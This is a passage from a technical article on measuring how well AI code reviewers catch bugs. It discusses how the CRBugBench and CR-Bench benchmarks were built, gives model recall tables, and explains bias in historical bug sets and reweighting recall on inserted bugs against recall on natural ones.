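Yang and colleagues give reviewers the change that introduced the bug. Their benchmark, CRBugBench, has 1,800 review tasks, with 1,000 from 98 open-source projects in five programming languages and 800 from two very large private code repositories at one company. The median open-source change adds or removes 189 lines.

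Half of the public tasks use bugs that reviewers caught before merging, taken from the review comments described earlier. The other half use bugs that people reported afterwards, which the researchers collected by working backwards from the fixes:

1. They started with 195,075 merged changes whose titles or labels suggested a bug fix. They kept the 57,725 that were linked to a bug report with a reasonably full description.
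2. They sampled up to 200 fixes per project and had a language model discard those that weren't for bugs, leaving 10,784.
3. For each fix, they listed the lines that it deleted or altered and looked up which earlier change had last touched them. They blamed the change responsible for most of those lines, which gave 8,846 pairs of a fix and a suspected cause.
4. They kept the 12 clearest pairs per project and had a model reject those in which the earlier change hadn't introduced the bug. After they also dropped poorly described reports, 689 pairs were left, from which they drew the 500 tasks.

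CR-Bench, the benchmark by Pereira and colleagues, uses a similar approach but starts from the fixes recorded in SWE-bench, a public collection of software repair tasks.

The table shows the share of known bugs that six of the ten models named among their five highest-ranked comments.

| Model | Bugs that reviewers caught before merging | Bugs found after merging | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
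| Claude Opus 5 | 79.6% | 64.2% | 15.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 70.0% | 46.6% | 23.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 65.6% | 49.0% | 16.6 |
| GPT-5.5 | 63.3% | 47.8% | 15.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 59.1% | 36.4% | 22.7 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 43.0% | 23.0% | 20.0 |

Claude Opus 5 averages 71.9% over both halves, the highest of the ten models. That figure covers only the public tasks, and the models did worse on the private code.

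All ten models did worse on bugs that people found after merging than on bugs that reviewers had noticed. The most likely explanation is that a bug one reviewer noticed is easier for another to notice.

Errors in the benchmark could account for part of the difference. Yang and colleagues checked 40 tasks and found three invalid. If 7.5% of all 1,000 public tasks were invalid, and all of those were bugs found after merging, they would make up 15% of that half. Opus 5's recall on the valid tasks in that half would then be 64.2% / 0.85, or about 76%, close to its 79.6% on the other half. This is an extreme case, but some of the invalid tasks probably are in that half, because tracing a fix back to its cause is more error-prone than reading a reviewer's comment.

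Yang and colleagues also tested which features of a task make a bug harder to catch. They fitted a regression, which estimates each feature's effect while holding the others constant, and reported the effects as odds ratios. If a reviewer catches half the bugs, the odds of catching one are 1 to 1, and multiplying those odds by 2.6 raises recall to 72%.

| Feature of the task | Odds of catching the bug multiplied by | Recall if it would otherwise be 50% |
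|---|---|---|
| Bug visible in the changed lines alone | 2.62 | 72% |
| High-severity bug | 1.91 | 66% |
| Larger change (one standard deviation, on a log scale) | 0.59 | 37% |
| Change intended to fix another bug | 0.52 | 34% |

The first row helps explain why mutants tend to be easy. A reviewer can usually catch a one-symbol mutant from the changed line and the specification. In Yang and colleagues' tasks, only 46.1% of the bugs in the public set and 22.8% in the private set were visible in the changed lines alone. Catching the rest required knowledge of other files or the project, or running the code. Mutants therefore represent the easier natural bugs, and changes of a few lines make them even easier to catch.

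### The bugs that nobody found

A collection of historical bugs tends to overstate a reviewer's recall because it contains only bugs that somebody found. This bias can also change which of two reviewers looks better.

Suppose a project has 200 natural bugs, 100 obvious and 100 obscure. People find 90 of the obvious bugs and 30 of the obscure ones, and those 120 become a benchmark. The table shows two imaginary reviewers whose chance of catching a bug depends only on whether it is obvious or obscure.

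| | Reviewer A | Reviewer B |
|---|---|---|
| Recall on obvious bugs | 80% | 70% |
| Recall on obscure bugs | 30% | 45% |
| Recall on all 200 bugs | 55% | 57.5% |
| Recall on the 120 in the benchmark | 67.5% | 63.8% |

The benchmark overstates the recall of both reviewers and ranks A above B, although B catches more of the bugs. Adding more bugs found in the same way would not help, because too many of them would also be obvious.

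The way researchers trace bugs also leaves some out. When a fix only adds lines, such as a missing check, there is no earlier line to trace, so the method that Yang and colleagues used for bugs found after merging will tend to miss bugs of omission. They also require a substantial bug report, which favours bugs that users noticed and took the trouble to describe.

Bugs that reviewers caught before merging reflect what those reviewers look for. Yang and colleagues found that people were better than the models at catching problems that make code hard to maintain, but worse at catching severe bugs and those that make software unreliable. A benchmark of bugs that people caught will therefore contain relatively few of the kinds people tend to miss, which are the ones a team would most like an AI reviewer to find.

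Inserted bugs can fill some of these gaps. An experimenter can delete a check as easily as change one, and nobody needs to have noticed the bug before. The set is still limited to bugs that a person, a rule or a model can produce. Results can also depend on which model inserts the bugs. In *Precise Debugging Benchmark*, the models under test repaired 83.1% of the bugs inserted by GPT-5.1-Codex and 67.6% of those inserted by Claude Sonnet 4.5. An experimenter who uses only one model may mistake features of its bugs for features of inserted bugs in general.

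### Reporting both and adjusting one by the other

Inserted and natural bugs have different weaknesses as test cases, so it is best to measure recall on both and report the results separately. A pooled figure depends mainly on how many bugs of each kind the experimenter had. Each figure should come with the number of bugs, an uncertainty interval, and the rate of false alarms on correct versions of the same code. The experimenter should also describe how the inserted bugs were made and how people found the natural ones.

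If a reviewer catches inserted and natural bugs at different rates, the next step is to see how much of the gap comes from the different mix of bugs in each set. Suppose a reviewer catches 150 of 200 inserted bugs (75%) and 30 of 50 natural bugs (60%). The experimenter labels each bug by whether it is visible in the changed lines.

| Inserted bugs | Number | Caught | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible in the changed lines | 160 | 136 | 85% |
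| Require other knowledge | 40 | 14 | 35% |
| All | 200 | 150 | 75% |

In this set, 80% of the bugs are visible. If 46% of the natural bugs are visible, the experimenter can reweight the inserted results to match:

$$0.46 \times 85\% + 0.54 \times 35\% = 58\%$$

This estimate is close to the 60% measured on natural bugs, so the mixture explains most of the gap. The same calculation gives about 46% with the 22.8% that Yang and colleagues found in private code. A team can therefore estimate recall for its own code by labelling a sample of its past bugs, without running another review.

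Reweighting works only if inserted and natural bugs within each group are equally hard for the reviewer to find. If measured recall on natural bugs had been 40%, a gap of 18 points would have remained after reweighting, and the experimenter would have needed to look for another cause, such as larger code changes or subtler mistakes. The labels for natural bugs also cover only bugs that somebody found, so hard-to-see bugs are probably more common than the labels suggest, and the reweighted figure is probably too high.

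Teams that update a reviewer often may not have new natural bugs for every version. They can use a fixed set of inserted bugs each time and adjust the result by the relationship they measured earlier. In the example, the odds of catching an inserted bug are 75 to 25, or 3, and the odds of catching a natural one are 60 to 40, or 1.5, so the adjustment factor is 0.5. If the next version catches 85% of the inserted bugs, its odds are 5.67, the adjusted odds are 2.83, and the estimated recall on natural bugs is

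$$\frac{2.83}{1 + 2.83} \approx 74\%$$

Multiplying recall itself by 60/75 would give 68%. The two methods give different results because they make different assumptions about how the gap changes as a reviewer improves. Only a new set of natural bugs can show which is closer. Adjusting the odds has the advantage that the resulting recall can never exceed 100%.

Either estimate is rough when the natural sample is small. The Wilson interval for 30 out of 50 is 46% to 72%. Applying the odds calculation to both ends of that range gives 62% to 83% for the new version, even if the results on inserted bugs were exact. More inserted bugs would not narrow this range, so extra effort is better spent on collecting natural ones.

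The adjustment factor may also change when the reviewer changes. A team should measure it again after switching to a different model or giving the reviewer access to more of the project, because a reviewer that can newly read other files will improve most on the bugs that mutants rarely represent.
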